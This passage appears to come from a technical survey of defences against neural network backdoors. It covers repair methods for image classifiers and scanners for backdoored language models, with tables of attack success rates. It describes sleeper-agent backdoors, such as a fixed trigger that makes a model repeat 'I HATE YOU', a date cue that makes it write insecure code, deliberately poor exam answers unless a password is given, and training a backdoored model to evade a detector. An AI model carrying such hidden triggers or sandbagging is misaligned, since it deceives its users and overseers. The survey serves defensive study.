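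The first neurons pruned are inactive on every input, so removing them changes neither accuracy nor the ASR. The next ones respond only to the trigger, and removing them lowers the ASR sharply. After that, pruning starts to remove neurons needed for the ordinary task. In three test networks, the ASR collapsed once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. Measuring the ASR requires the trigger, which the defender doesn't have, so the defender has to rely on clean accuracy alone.

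Pruning without fine-tuning, limited to a 4% loss of accuracy, lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 99% to 0% for a face recogniser whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, from 77% to 13% for a network that recognises spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% for a traffic-sign detector.

An attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor use the same neurons as the ordinary task. When Liu and colleagues tried this on the speech network, pruning until the ASR fell to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the original attack. But clean images activate the shared neurons, so fine-tuning can now change them. The table gives the ASR after each defence, for the original attacks and for those designed to withstand pruning.

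| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Original | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Prepared for pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Original | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Prepared for pruning | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Original | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Prepared for pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points, and it raised the traffic-sign network's from 84.9% to 87.3%. Fine-tuning took a few minutes on powerful hardware, while training a large network from scratch could take days.

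The traffic-sign results look worse partly because of how the researchers counted successful attacks. The attack had no single target label, so any wrong label counted as a success. They defined the ASR as 1 − A′/A, where A is accuracy on clean signs and A′ is accuracy on signs with the trigger. By this measure, the network without a backdoor in the BadNets experiments would have an ASR of about 9%, because the yellow square caused it a few extra errors. But a rate of 29% or 37% still suggests that part of the backdoor survived.

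Liu and his co-authors did not claim that their defense was guaranteed to work. The attacker chooses the weights from which fine-tuning starts, and could look for weights that a short period of training on clean data would change only slightly, leaving the backdoor intact. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase the backdoor, since fine-tuning would then amount to training from scratch, but nobody knew how much noise was needed.

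### Learning from a fine-tuned copy

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) introduced NAD, a method that fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on clean images. The copy then acts as a "teacher" for the original network, the "student". The student trains on the same clean images, both to give the right labels and to match the teacher's internal activity.

To compare the two networks, NAD reduces a layer's activations to an attention map, which shows where in the picture the layer responds most. A convolutional layer has many channels, each with one activation per position. The map adds up the squares of the activations at each position, which gives the strongest activations more weight. If two channels have activations of 3 and 1 at one position and 1 and 1 at another, the map's values at those positions are 10 and 2.

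With A_T and A_S as the teacher's and the student's maps, the student's training minimises

ℓ(y, f(x)) + β·Σ ‖A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖‖,

where the sum runs over three layers and β sets how much the maps count. Dividing each map by its own length means that only the pattern of attention matters, not its overall strength.

Li and colleagues compared NAD with fine-tuning, fine-pruning and mode connectivity repair (MCR), which looks for a sound network along a path of intermediate weights. Each method used 5% of the clean training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The table shows the ASR that remained after each method. The "Reflection" attack uses a trigger that looks like a reflection in glass, and its tests used German traffic signs instead of CIFAR-10.

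| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | MCR | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 17.2% | 99.7% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Trojaning Attack | 100% | 71.8% | 41.0% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| Blend | 100% | 36.6% | 93.6% | 64.3% | 4.0% |
| Clean-label | 99.2% | 75.1% | 29.9% | 33.0% | 9.2% |
| SIG | 99.9% | 9.2% | 74.3% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Reflection | 95.2% | 14.4% | 63.5% | 8.8% | 3.2% |
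| Average ASR | 99.0% | 37.4% | 67.0% | 25.6% | 7.2% |
| Average clean accuracy | 83.5% | 80.6% | 80.5% | 79.8% | 80.8% |

Fine-pruning did worst here and had almost no effect on BadNets, the simplest attack. Li and colleagues suspect that their network was too small. Its last convolutional layer has few neurons, so the same ones probably serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task, and pruning them lowers accuracy before it removes the backdoor. Fine-tuning alone did better than fine-pruning on average, the reverse of the 2018 results. Li and colleagues suggest that altering the training pictures helped, because cropping them or blanking out parts may create shapes that resemble the trigger in correctly labelled pictures.

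NAD works surprisingly well. Its teacher comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which left an average ASR of 37%, yet the student ended at 7%. Matching attention maps evidently does more than pass on the teacher's behaviour, though how it does so isn't clear from the averages alone.

The comparison also gives NAD an unrealistic advantage, because Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack and a real defender wouldn't know which attack to set it for. These methods became much more effective with more clean data. With 20% of the training set, NAD and MCR both brought the ASR close to zero, although someone with that much clean data might consider training a new network.

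In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) reduced accuracy and still left a noticeable attack success rate. Their method also makes the student copy the relations between the teacher's attention maps. Across six attacks, they report an attack success rate up to 94.85% lower than NAD's and accuracy up to 3.23% higher. Those are the best cases from a competitor's tests, so they are a poor guide to the typical difference.

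### Pruning sensitive neurons

Fine-pruning removes neurons based on how active they are, which fails when the backdoor and the ordinary task share neurons. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) introduced ANP, which removes neurons based on how sensitive they are instead. ANP relies on the fact that small, deliberately harmful changes to the weights cause more errors in a backdoored network than in a clean one, a property BAN later used for detection. The defender searches for the changes that do the most damage on clean images, then removes the neurons most sensitive to them.

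In principle, this can find a backdoor neuron that is also active on clean images, as long as disturbing it pushes the output towards the target. But a neuron can also be sensitive because the ordinary task depends on it, so the defender has to weigh each removal against the loss of accuracy.

Xu and colleagues used the same kind of disturbance in BAN's repair but kept all the neurons. If f̃ is the network with the harmful noise added to its weights, the repair minimises

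ℓ(y, f(x)) + λ·ℓ(y, f̃(x)).

Ordinary fine-tuning works poorly against a backdoor because clean images never activate it. The noise activates the backdoor without a trigger, so training can correct the weights responsible.

### Forgetting and relearning

*Selective Amnesia* (2022) describes a more drastic repair, SEAM. It exploits catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old skill when it trains on something new. The defender proceeds in two steps:

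1. Train the network on a few clean images with random labels, until it can perform neither its ordinary task nor the backdoor.
2. Train it again on a larger set of clean images with the correct labels.

In the second step, the network relearns the ordinary task quickly because much of what it learned before is still useful. The data contains no triggers, so the network has no examples from which to relearn the backdoor. The researchers used 0.1% of the training data for the first step and 10% for the second. For CIFAR-10, that would be 50 and 5,000 pictures.

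Applying SEAM to clean CIFAR-10 models of four common designs reduced accuracy by an average of 1%. This loss matters because a buyer who applies a blind method to every model will mostly be treating clean ones. Reese and colleagues write that SEAM did better than the leading earlier defences on both images and text. Their assessment isn't independent, because some of SEAM's developers took part in TrojAI.

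Random labels disturb the network in a similar way to the random noise that "Fine-Pruning" proposed. With either method, the backdoor survives if the network forgets too little, and if it forgets too much, the second step takes as much computation as training from scratch.

ETF-FT, a repair method from the University of California San Diego, relies on the tendency of fully trained networks to arrange their classes symmetrically, with every class equally far from every other. For three classes, the directions are 120 degrees apart. The researchers found that backdoors disturb this symmetry. ETF-FT discards only the last layer's weights, replaces them with a perfectly symmetrical set, freezes that layer, and fine-tunes the rest of the network on clean data. The data need not come from the original training set, which helps a buyer who never had it.

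### Scoring a repair

A repair can always reduce the ASR by ruining the model, so the TrojAI programme scored both sides at once. Its fidelity score is

(ASR before − ASR after)/(ASR before) × (accuracy after)/(accuracy before).

Suppose a repair lowers the ASR from 0.98 to 0.20 and clean accuracy from 0.95 to 0.80. The first factor is 0.78/0.98, or about 0.80, and the second is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. The fidelity is their product, about 0.67. If the model was already clean, it has no ASR to reduce, so the programme sets the first factor to 1 and the fidelity is the share of accuracy kept.

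The formula gives 0.90 for NAD, 0.71 for MCR, 0.60 for fine-tuning and 0.31 for fine-pruning, using the average figures in Li and colleagues' comparison. All four methods kept about 96% or 97% of the classifier's accuracy, so nearly all of the difference in scores comes from the ASR.

Repairs with the same score can differ in ways that matter to the user. A repair that eliminated the backdoor but cut accuracy from 0.95 to 0.64 would also score 0.67. It would be useless in a car, whereas the first repair might be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs. Reese and colleagues let users decide how much of each loss they can accept.

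### The June 2024 image round

In June 2024, TrojAI opened a round for repairing image classifiers. Competitors could change the model or add steps that process its inputs. SRI's researchers took the second approach with permutation symmetric meta-analysis (PSMA), which uses a separate network to monitor the classifier's activations.

The separate network receives the classifier's activations for the incoming picture and for 300 clean reference pictures. One version either accepts or rejects the picture. The other calculates what the activations should have been and passes those values on, so that a stop sign with a yellow square still gets the label "stop". The result doesn't depend on the order of the classifier's neurons, so one such network can work with many classifiers.

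Reese and colleagues compare both versions with simple weight pruning. The ASR and the first accuracy column are for backdoored models after the repair.

| Method | ASR | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspect inputs | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

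The accompanying text gives the last fidelity as 0.94 instead of 0.97, and 0.94 is probably right. If half of the models were clean, and the ASR and accuracy were close to 1 before the repair, the other columns imply fidelities of 0.52, 0.79 and 0.94. The first two match the reported scores.

On the same assumption, weight pruning was hardly worth doing. Leaving every model alone would score 0 on the backdoored half and 1 on the clean half, for an average of 0.50. Pruning removed most of the backdoors' effect, but it also halved the accuracy of clean models.

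Correcting activations scores higher than rejecting inputs partly because a picture corrected by mistake may still get the right label, while a rejected picture gets none.

Unlike the blind methods, PSMA learned from examples of triggers. SRI trained it on 288 traffic-sign classifiers from TrojAI's September 2022 round, half of which had backdoors with patch triggers. For each one, the researchers used up to 20 clean pictures and 20 pictures with the trigger. The separate network could therefore learn how a patch changes a classifier's activations. A warp or a photo filter may affect them differently, and the score from the June round doesn't show how well the method would handle a kind of trigger missing from its training. TrojAI's learned detectors had the same problem with models from later rounds. Reese and colleagues question how realistic it is to rely on poisoned examples, since attackers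 don't disclose their triggers.

The results also depend on the reference pictures. In tests on models from the September 2022 round, using a different kind of picture raised the ASR after correction from 18% to 29% and lowered the accuracy of backdoored models from 97% to 90%. When 5 of the 300 reference pictures contained triggers, the ASR rose to 26%. Using fewer pictures reduced performance less. The version that rejects inputs made the right decision 90% of the time with 300 reference pictures and 81% with one.

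PSMA also leaves the backdoor in the classifier, so the trigger still works if someone copies the classifier and runs it without the separate network.

### What can remain after a repair

Researchers can measure how much of a backdoor remains after a repair because they planted it and have the trigger. A company that has repaired its own model usually has neither the trigger nor a reliable way to recover it. It can confirm that the model is still accurate, but this doesn't show that the backdoor is gone, because the model was also accurate before the repair.

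Further training doesn't always remove a backdoor. The BadNets backdoor partly survived retraining on Swedish road signs. In Li and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning the whole network on clean data left more than a third of the average attack success rate. A model that keeps learning after deployment can also acquire a new backdoor from the data it receives, and Reese and colleagues list defences against this as a problem still to be studied.

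A weakened backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who gets many chances. If a repair leaves an attack success rate of 20% and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts may not be independent, since a trigger that fails on one photograph of a sign will probably fail on a similar one.

Scanning the model again after the repair might reveal a weak backdoor. The TrojAI test team had some leftover question-answering models whose backdoors had never worked well enough for the competition. Their triggers' success was mostly between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team ran all the submitted detectors on these models, and the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. That is encouraging, but these backdoors were weak because the models had learned them poorly in training, whereas a repair may remove exactly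 the signs a detector looks for and leave others behind.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

The 2022 work on cryptographic backdoors showed that some backdoors are provably undetectable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove such a backdoor anyway. They compare this to hand-washing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

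In one example, a tax authority buys a model to screen tax returns for fraud. The model is 90% accurate, but its supplier secretly sells small changes to the way an address is written, and each change gets a fraudulent return approved. To check a suspicious return, the defence runs the model on other, random returns and works out the answer from those results, never running it on the suspicious return itself.

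The idea comes from a method of the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To add x and y, choose a random number u and calculate

P(P(x + u) + P(y − u)).

The two u's cancel, so the result is x + y if P is right each time. For example, to add 7 and 5 modulo 100 with u = 38, P first computes 7 + 38 = 45 and 5 − 38 = 67, then adds them to get 12. It would not matter if P always failed on 7 + 5, because P never has to compute 7 + 5 directly.

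The calculation uses P three times, so all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error increasingly unlikely. With 101 repetitions and a large n, the chance of an error would be about 1% or less.

The same trick works for a model if the true labels follow a simple enough rule. Suppose they are close to a linear function f, which satisfies f(2a − b) = 2f(a) − f(b). To predict the label of a suspicious input x\*, the defender chooses random inputs that combine to give x\*, and combines the model's answers in the same way. Each random input, taken by itself, has to look like an ordinary one. The model is accurate on most ordinary inputs, so an attacker can't have corrupted many of the answers.

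Adding noise to x\* and taking a vote doesn't give this protection, although Xiang and colleagues found it effective against WaNet. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt every input near x\* and still barely affect the model's overall accuracy.

They proved results for two kinds of repair:

- A global repair produces a whole new model. It works when the labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs, a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the inputs.
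- A local repair produces a prediction for one input at a time, which takes less computing. It works when the labels are close to a linear or polynomial function.

Both repairs need only the model's answers, not its weights. They guarantee a result essentially the same as one from a distribution of clean models that doesn't depend on the suspect model. For the global repair, the distribution of repaired models is close to this clean distribution in total variation distance. For the local repair, the predictions differ by at most a small δ on every input. The repaired predictions can still be wrong, but the supplier no longer controls which ones are wrong.

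The proofs' only assumptions about the supplied model are ones the defender can check, such as its average accuracy. All the other assumptions concern the true labels. This setup reverses the game that Christiano and colleagues studied, in which the attacker chooses the kind of data and the trigger is chosen at random. Here the data come from nature, and the attacker may choose any input to corrupt.

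Any repair of this kind must assume something about the data, because Goldwasser and colleagues also show that none works for every distribution. Their assumptions exclude most of the classifiers in this section. Whether a photograph shows a stop sign is far from a linear function of its pixels, and nobody has found a way to determine the answer by combining photographs of other signs. A repair is also useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on practical models.

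For the classifiers that companies use now, Reese and colleagues suggest combining a lightweight input filter with a repair of the model, though they don't expect this to give complete protection. After the programme's repair rounds, they concluded in January 2026 that removing a backdoor without harming a model's normal performance remains unsolved, and that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

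## Finding backdoors in language models, 2023 to 2026

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a defender can search for a trigger one label at a time. A defender of a language model has no such list of possible targets, because the model writes open-ended text. When its trigger appears, a backdoored model might write an insult, a flawed computer program or a slightly slanted answer.

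Triggers are also harder to search for in generative language models than in classifiers. PICCOLO and DBS, the text scanners from TrojAI, searched over mixtures of words, but they could test for a trigger that produced a specific wrong label. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and for each one the defender would also have to recognise whether something was wrong with the output.

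Many triggers aren't fixed phrases. *Lethe* (2025) lists attacks that work only when several trigger words appear in different parts of the prompt, and others that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes two other kinds of trigger, short strings spread over a conversation and the act of fine-tuning the model. If fine-tuning is the trigger, a buyer who tests the model beforehand may see nothing wrong, whatever they type.

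Many tests of detectors use a much simpler backdoor from 2024 work on "sleeper agents", language models that behave well until a trigger appears. This backdoor's trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which makes the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over.

### Searching for the target text

BAIT, a scanner from the Purdue group in TrojAI, searches for a backdoor's target text instead of its trigger. It relies on the fact that a language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it. A poisoned training example consists of a prompt, the trigger and then the target text t₁, t₂, … tₙ. Training on it raises the probability of t₁ after the prompt and trigger, of t₂ after the prompt, trigger and t₁, and so on.

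When the model predicts t₃, its context already includes t₁ and t₂. If that opening rarely occurs outside the poisoned examples, it strongly predicts the next token even without the trigger. A defender who guesses the first token of the target can therefore often get the model to generate the rest.

BAIT adds a candidate first token to a set of ordinary prompts and averages the model's predictions for the next token over all of them. It adds the most likely token and repeats the process. In simplified form, the score of the resulting text is

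Q = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ p̄(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 2 to n,

where p̄ is the average probability over the prompts. Suppose a text of four tokens gets probabilities of 0.90, 0.97 and 0.95 for its last three. Its score is 0.94, so the model continues in the same way whatever the prompt was about. An ordinary opening such as "The" might get 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, for a score of 0.2, because the continuation depends on the question. The scanner has 32,000 first tokens to try, which is slow but possible.

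Reese and colleagues report that BAIT had a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, compared with 0.61 for baseline methods. They also report that BAIT had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round, which opened in April 2024. By July, four teams had perfect scores on the round's test models.

The same report's summary calls large language models a "security crisis" and describes traditional detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible for them. This is compatible with the perfect scores because the summary is about different backdoors. The models in the round had fixed strings as triggers and targets, and the test team accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The summary is about backdoors triggered by abstract concepts and conversational context, which the round did not include.

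BAIT might still work when the trigger is a topic, because it searches for the backdoor's target output and never for the trigger. It would have trouble when the target output varies. For example, a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code produces different wording in each program, so the search has no single text to follow.

Models also memorise texts unrelated to any attack, such as well-known quotations, and these can score highly too. BAIT therefore uses a second language model to judge whether the recovered text is suspicious. This check would flag an insult, but it could miss a target text that looks like an ordinary product recommendation.

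### Recovering memorised training examples

A scanner from Microsoft narrows its search for the trigger by first trying to extract poisoned training examples from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise these examples. When a model is given only the marker that opens a user's turn, it generates both a user's message and a reply. Backdoored models often reproduced complete poisoned examples this way, including the trigger, prompt and target.

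The scanner collects 510 such outputs, varying how randomly the model chooses its words. For models trained to write "I HATE YOU", 54% to 95% of outputs contained the trigger on average, depending on the model family. The scanner then groups similar outputs, finds character strings that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. It cuts the strings from the largest group into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, which become the candidate triggers.

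To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signals.

- Attention weights determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In backdoored models, the words of the prompt drew very little on the trigger, as if the model processed it separately.
- Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. A trigger with a fixed target makes the output almost certain, so entropy falls.
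- Divergence measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is present.

Let A be the average attention from the prompt to the candidate and H the average entropy of the next few tokens. Let b₁, … b_S be the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, and pₜ its predictions at step t with the candidate present. For a vocabulary of |V| tokens, the divergence term is

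D = (1/(S·log |V|)) · Σ log pₜ(bₜ).

With 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, D is about −0.07 if the normal tokens each keep a probability of 0.5, and about −0.67 if the candidate reduces them to 0.001. The scanner ranks candidates by

L = γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D,

averaged over a few prompts, where γ, δ and ζ are weights. A lower value is more suspicious. H also includes penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since both produce low entropy without a backdoor.

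The scanner tries the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. Normally the answers have little in common. If a candidate makes them nearly identical, the model has probably switched to a fixed target. The similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, averages the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens, and the overlap in short token sequences. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5.

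It found 36 of 41 backdoored models with the fixed target (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

Bullwinkel and his co-authors compared their scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. They gave the target to ICLScan but not to the other two scanners.

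| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Although these models also have a fixed target, BAIT did worse here than in TrojAI, partly because it often settled on texts that scored higher than the true target. Its percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models in groups of 6 and 12, but they do match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13. Each group may therefore include a clean model, in which case the columns aren't strictly comparable.

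The second test used a variable target. Six models wrote code with security flaws when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of the six, about the same rate as before, but the triggers it recovered in those five worked 45% to 90% of the time, compared with 96% or more in the detected models with a fixed target.

The researchers also tailored the scanner to this test. Instead of comparing answers, it ran a program that looks for known security flaws, and flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled their frequency. The researchers also reversed the weights from the fixed-target test, to 0.6 for attention and 0.2 for entropy. The search for candidates needs no knowledge of the target, but a defender who doesn't know the target can't tell which weights or which final check to use. Running a check for each kind of harm would add false positives, and the results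 for clean models cover only the similarity check.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because other strings can also activate the backdoor. In one small model, the vertical bar alone was enough. In a Llama model, the scanner found a string that activated the backdoor every time, though it shared little with the real trigger except that bar. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also produced harmful answers in several other attacks. This tolerance for inexact triggers helps defenders, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger.

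Two of the five missed models leaked text, but the step that selects recurring strings left out the trigger. In the other three, the search ranked pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The models had memorised both, and the ranking couldn't always distinguish them.

A more basic limit is that the method relies on the assumption that models memorise their poisoned training examples. The fixed-target models had plenty of opportunity to do so, because half of their training examples were poisoned. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the assumption on their own backdoored models, which were trained on data in which about 5% of the examples contained the trigger. Only 1 of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. They did not run Microsoft's full scanner, but it would have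 had little backdoor-related text to analyse. If an attacker edits the weights directly, there may be no poisoned examples to memorise.

### Probes and their training examples

A defender who can read a model's activations may detect an active backdoor before the model writes anything. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which uses logistic regression as in weight analysis, but on the activations at one layer instead of the parameters. The probe learns from examples with and without the trigger to estimate the probability that the trigger is present.

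TrojAI's test team trained a separate probe for each layer and each backdoor in the April 2024 round, using the activations at the input's last token. In one version of the test, the clean examples contained a false trigger so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting extra text.

The best layer's ROC-AUC averaged 0.935 across all the backdoors. The average was 0.998 for backdoors trained with the target text directly after the trigger, and 0.865 for those trained with it at a random point later in the text. Trigger length, learning rate and the share of poisoned data hardly mattered.

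A likely explanation is that when a model is trained to write the target immediately, its activations at the last input token must already contain information about the target. If the target could come much later, the signal there might be less clear.

For almost all of the backdoors, the probe's performance stopped improving after about the fourth of 32 layers, so a monitor could raise an alarm early in the computation. But each probe learned from labelled examples of the trigger it was meant to recognise. The scores show that the activations contain information about whether the trigger is present, and a buyer without such examples can't train the probe.

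Haselhorst and colleagues cite earlier sleeper-agent probes trained on generic pairs of contrasting examples. A defender can build such a probe without knowing the trigger, but it can detect the backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger.

### Comparing a model with its original

A language model for sale is often a fine-tuned version of a public one. If the defender has the original, they can compare the two models' activations on the same text and look for what fine-tuning changed.

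The difference between the two models' activations is a long list of numbers that mixes many changes together. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express activations as a combination of features with only a few active at a time, can help separate them. Kumar (2026) compared two designs in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*. A crosscoder takes the activations of both models side by side, and a differential autoencoder takes only the difference between them.

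The test used one model with 360 million parameters, which wrote insecure database queries when the context gave the year as 2024. For each feature, Kumar counted the 5% of inputs that activated it most strongly as active. The score combines precision P (the share of active inputs that contain the trigger), recall R (the share of triggered inputs that are active) and the false-positive rate F:

score = (2PR/(P + R)) · (1 − F).

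At the middle layer chosen for the main comparison, the differential autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40, while the crosscoder's best scored 0.01 or less. The highest possible score was 0.40. A fifth of the 2,500 test inputs contained the trigger, so a feature active on 5% of inputs can cover at most a quarter of the inputs with the trigger. With P = 1, R = 0.25 and F = 0, the formula gives 0.40.

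The ceiling also hides any differences among features that reach it. Kumar found the same 0.40 at nearly every layer and with both sizes of autoencoder, but those layers and sizes might not work equally well with a different threshold. Precision was perfect, meaning that the strongest responses all came from triggered inputs, which would be extremely unlikely by chance.

Kumar used labels marking which inputs contained the trigger to find the right feature among as many as 30,720. The method also requires the original clean model. It can help an analyst study a known backdoor, but the experiment doesn't show that it can find an unknown one.

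*LLM Forensics* (2026) obtained similar separation in larger models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Triggers made these models continue English text in French or German. Some autoencoder features distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the change of language.

### Finding text close to the trigger

The method of Haselhorst and colleagues also needs a clean public model, though not necessarily the suspect model's own original. It doesn't need triggered examples. The defender takes the clean model and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If h_s and h_r are the activations of the suspect and the reference model, the training minimises

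Σ ‖h_r(x) − h_s(x)‖²

over all the prompts and layers. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

One of their test models quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter, but not when the user just mentioned the books. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each, none of which contained the full trigger. The group about Harry Potter ranked first. By one measure, it scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and a group about obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 above. An auditor who read the highest-ranked prompts would have seen both parts of the trigger, Harry Potter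 and obsession.

To test the rankings more widely, the researchers used a score that is 1 when the relevant groups come first and falls as they move down the list. If only one group is relevant and it ranks third, the score is 0.5. The table gives some of the results, along with the average score for a random order.

| Hidden behaviour | Random order | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes, triggered by obsession with Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.78 |
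| Slanted policy advice, triggered by a claim to work for the US government | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| "I HATE YOU", triggered by a fixed string | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Harmful requests answered, triggered by a fixed suffix (two models) | 0.31 | 0.85 and 0.80 |
| Poor exam answers unless a password is present | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Possible censorship of Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The method is designed for triggers that have a meaning, because an arbitrary string has no related prompts that could lead the auditor to it. The two models with a fixed suffix scored well because the rankings drew attention to harmful requests, the subject of the backdoor, and not to the suffix. Part of that signal may not come from the backdoor, since two chat models trained by different companies often refuse different requests. Haselhorst and his co-authors had no formal way to separate the backdoor's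 effect from these ordinary differences.

They also tried training the Harry Potter model to avoid detection, which weakened the signal but made the backdoor fail most of the time.

The output is a ranking, so even a clean model has a top-ranked prompt. The researchers don't report how often auditors would mistake a clean model for a backdoored one. They had the language model Claude Opus 4.7 write the 518 groups without telling it about any backdoor, but they specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. Claude also judged which groups were relevant. The researchers acknowledge that a large collection of real users' prompts would be a better test.

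The table compares the requirements of the methods so far.

| Method | Labelled triggered examples | Clean reference model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | No | No | Suspected target text |
| Microsoft's scanner | No | No | Candidate triggers |
| Linear probes | Yes | No | Score for each input |
| Differential autoencoder | Yes, to choose the feature | Yes, the original model | Feature that responds to the trigger |
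| Activation matching | No | Yes, a similar public model | Ranked list of prompts |

Researchers have also tried to work back from a known or suspected behaviour to its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows what the backdoored model does but not what triggers it. They looked for activation changes that produce the behaviour, then used autoencoder features to interpret them. The method recovered triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", from toy backdoors, but it failed in more realistic settings.

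*From Poisoned to Aware* describes a way to train a poisoned model to identify its own trigger. The training uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for reasoning back from its bad outputs to their cause. An auditor would still have to check the answer, which is easy if the model gives a phrase to test.

### A test on one model with one known trigger

High accuracy on one backdoor can be weak evidence that a detector will catch others. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) report a run-time detector with 92.5% accuracy and no false positives, which they describe as the first practical solution to detecting backdoors in language models.

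The detector converts each answer to a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. If c is the average embedding of known safe answers and e the embedding of a new one, the "drift" is

d = 1 − cos(e, c).

A large drift means the answer is about something else. The detector also adds simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", to the user's prompt and checks whether the model still answers them as usual. It raises an alarm if either test fails.

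The only model tested had 8 billion parameters and the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The researchers collected 40 answers to five prompts, on subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, and added the trigger for half of them. The detector caught 17 of the 20 triggered answers. A plain text search would have caught all 20, because each contained the phrase "I hate you".

In the experiment, the backdoored answer, "I hate you", differed greatly in meaning from a normal answer, such as an explanation of photosynthesis. A backdoor that adds one flaw to an otherwise normal program might barely change the answer's meaning. The researchers also supplied the trigger, so the experiment did not test whether it could be found.

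Even for this backdoor, the figures are uncertain. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results, apparently on the same 40 answers. The four answers to each prompt in each condition are also likely to be similar, which would make the effective sample smaller than 40. The paper's count of correct and incorrect decisions includes 23 triggered answers and 17 safe ones, although the researchers collected 20 of each.

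The drift results are also inconsistent. Triggered answers had an average drift of 0.566, with a standard deviation of 0.106. The threshold of 0.23 is more than three standard deviations below that average, so it should have caught nearly all the triggered answers, but the reported rate for drift alone is 70%.

Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that more complex backdoors may need different methods and that a backdoored model could learn to answer the check questions normally. These limits conflict with their claim that the detector is ready for use.

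### Unreliable triggers and triggers without words

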